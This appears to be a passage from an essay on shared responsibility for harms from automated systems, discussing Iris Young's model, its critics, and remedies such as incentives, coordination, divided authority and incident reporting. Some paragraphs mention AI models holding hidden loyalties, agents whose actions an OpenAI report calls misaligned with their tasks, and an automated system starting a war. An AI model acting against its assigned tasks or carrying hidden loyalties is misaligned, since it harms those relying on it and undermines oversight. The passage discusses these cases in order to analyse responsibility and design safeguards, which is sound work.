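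How much each participant should do depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others. If automated lending leaves a region without credit, for example, a large bank has power over the process and profits from it, while the refused borrowers have little power but a strong interest in change. Under this model the borrowers share the responsibility too, and could act on it by organising a complaint, for instance.

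One objection to the model, from Gunnemyr's *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, is that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. The lending case shows why this may be right. A borrower with no other source of credit takes part but can change almost nothing, while a retired regulator who has never used the software may know exactly how to fix it.

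Others think Iris Young lets people off too easily. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that her model plays down the culpability of American voters, who continued the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. Rastogi (2025) argues that political responsibility cannot be separated from moral responsibility, because people may still deserve scrutiny and even blame for how they meet their political responsibility. Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, defends the model but admits a "punishment dilemma". Blame does not suit a harm with no identifiable perpetrator, yet letting everyone go unpunished seems intolerable.

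A warning is one way out of this dilemma. Iris Young thought that we may criticise people who do nothing about an injustice but should not call them guilty. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that if someone has a duty to act now and does not, then by next year they have failed in that duty, and we can blame them.

Nussbaum's point is persuasive, but it applies only if the warning described the actual harm and the person could have done something about it without an unbearable sacrifice. A small bank that learns what automated lending is doing to a region may have to choose between continuing and closing. A finance minister who learns the same thing can change the rules for every bank. If he does nothing, he has chosen to let the harm continue, even though he did not choose to start it.

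Choosing to let a harm continue is not the same as planning it. The minister may regret the harm but tolerate it for the tax revenue. One way to test whether he wants the harm itself is to offer him a cheap remedy that keeps the benefit he says he wants. If a petrol company claims to use pricing software only to save labour, a regulator could offer it a version that saves the same labour without reacting to rivals' prices. A company that refuses for no good reason probably wants the high prices.

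In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), Maeve McKeown similarly divides structural injustices into those that no one is in a position to end, those that powerful actors could end but do not, and those that powerful actors deliberately keep going for their own gain. An injustice might move from one group to another as people learn more about it.

### Remedies for structural causes

If people lose influence because of a pressure that anyone in their position would feel, a government has to change that pressure, which it can do by changing financial incentives. A benefits agency that had to compensate every claimant it wrongly refused would have a reason to keep staff who can catch errors, whoever ran it. Critch supports a more ambitious proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, who want private regulators to compete to supply oversight of AI. Competition would then encourage better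 regulation as well as faster automation. But the government would have to supervise these regulators closely, because companies might choose the most lenient one.

Coordination helps when each company would accept a restriction if its rivals did too. Critch observes that it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to leave the group. A bank may likewise fight a rule that applies to it alone but accept the same rule for the whole industry. An agreement between companies needs inspections and some penalty for cheating, and competitors who meet to discuss safety must not use the meeting to fix prices.

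Keeping people in decision-making roles preserves the ability to change course. An agency could keep enough trained staff to decide claims without software for a month, and a law could require every bank to employ loan officers. But the staff need the authority to disagree with the software. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use automated systems to detect attacks, and one system malfunctions and starts a catastrophic war. The same thing happens in a version where people make the final decision, because their governments have publicly instructed them to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack.

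### Remedies for plans

Countering a plan means finding the planner, limiting what he can do alone and deterring the attempt. Detection depends on records that he does not control. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) takes aviation as a model, where formal reporting systems collect data on near misses as well as accidents. A near miss may reveal an intention before anyone succeeds in carrying it out. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones for the "motives" behind them and the training conditions that produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do this or check the results.

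Dividing authority makes even an undetected plan harder to carry out. A law could require two officials from different departments to approve any change to the instructions of an agency's AI systems. Agencies could also buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one model would not affect them all. These measures make routine work slower and more expensive, and the two-official rule fails if both officials answer to the same minister.

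Sanctions work on people who fear losing their money, job or freedom, and it would be unwise to assume that AI agents do. The equivalent for agents is to withdraw their access, retrain or retire the model, and hold the company liable so that its managers have a reason to prevent the next attempt. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its models' actions were misaligned with the tasks it had given them. So punishing a manager for ordering the attack would have made no sense, but penalising the company for ignoring alerts could improve its monitoring.

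### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a government mistakes competition for a plot and prosecutes the wholesaler's supplier. Even if it wins, other suppliers still have a reason to offer cheap software, and wholesalers still have a reason to dismiss staff. The government will have spent two years punishing one person, and may believe it has solved the problem. If it loses, the next prosecutor will find it harder to persuade a court when there really is a plot.

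The opposite mistake can be worse. If the supplier has a plan and the government sees only competition, the government might subsidise wholesalers to modernise their software. The supplier would reach his goal sooner and at public expense. Structural remedies are also usually slow, which gives a planner time to destroy evidence or remove the people who could stop him.

Calling a process structural can also make it seem inevitable. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also points out that beliefs about the future can be self-fulfilling. If officials believe nobody can resist automation, they may stop training the staff who would have made resistance possible.

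Some measures do so little harm that an investigator can reasonably take them even when a plan is unlikely. In the wholesaler's case, suppose an order to preserve the supplier's messages does 1 unit of harm, and losing them would do 30 if he had a plan. At an 8% chance of a plan, the order prevents 2.4 units of expected harm, so it is worth making before anyone finds signs of concealment.

Suspending his contract is a harder decision. If suspension would lose 20 when he is innocent and save 30 when he is not, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a plan is above 40%. The investigator should not suspend the contract at 8%, but could reasonably do so at 50%. Even then, she should not punish him, because the evidence does not yet make his guilt more likely than his innocence.
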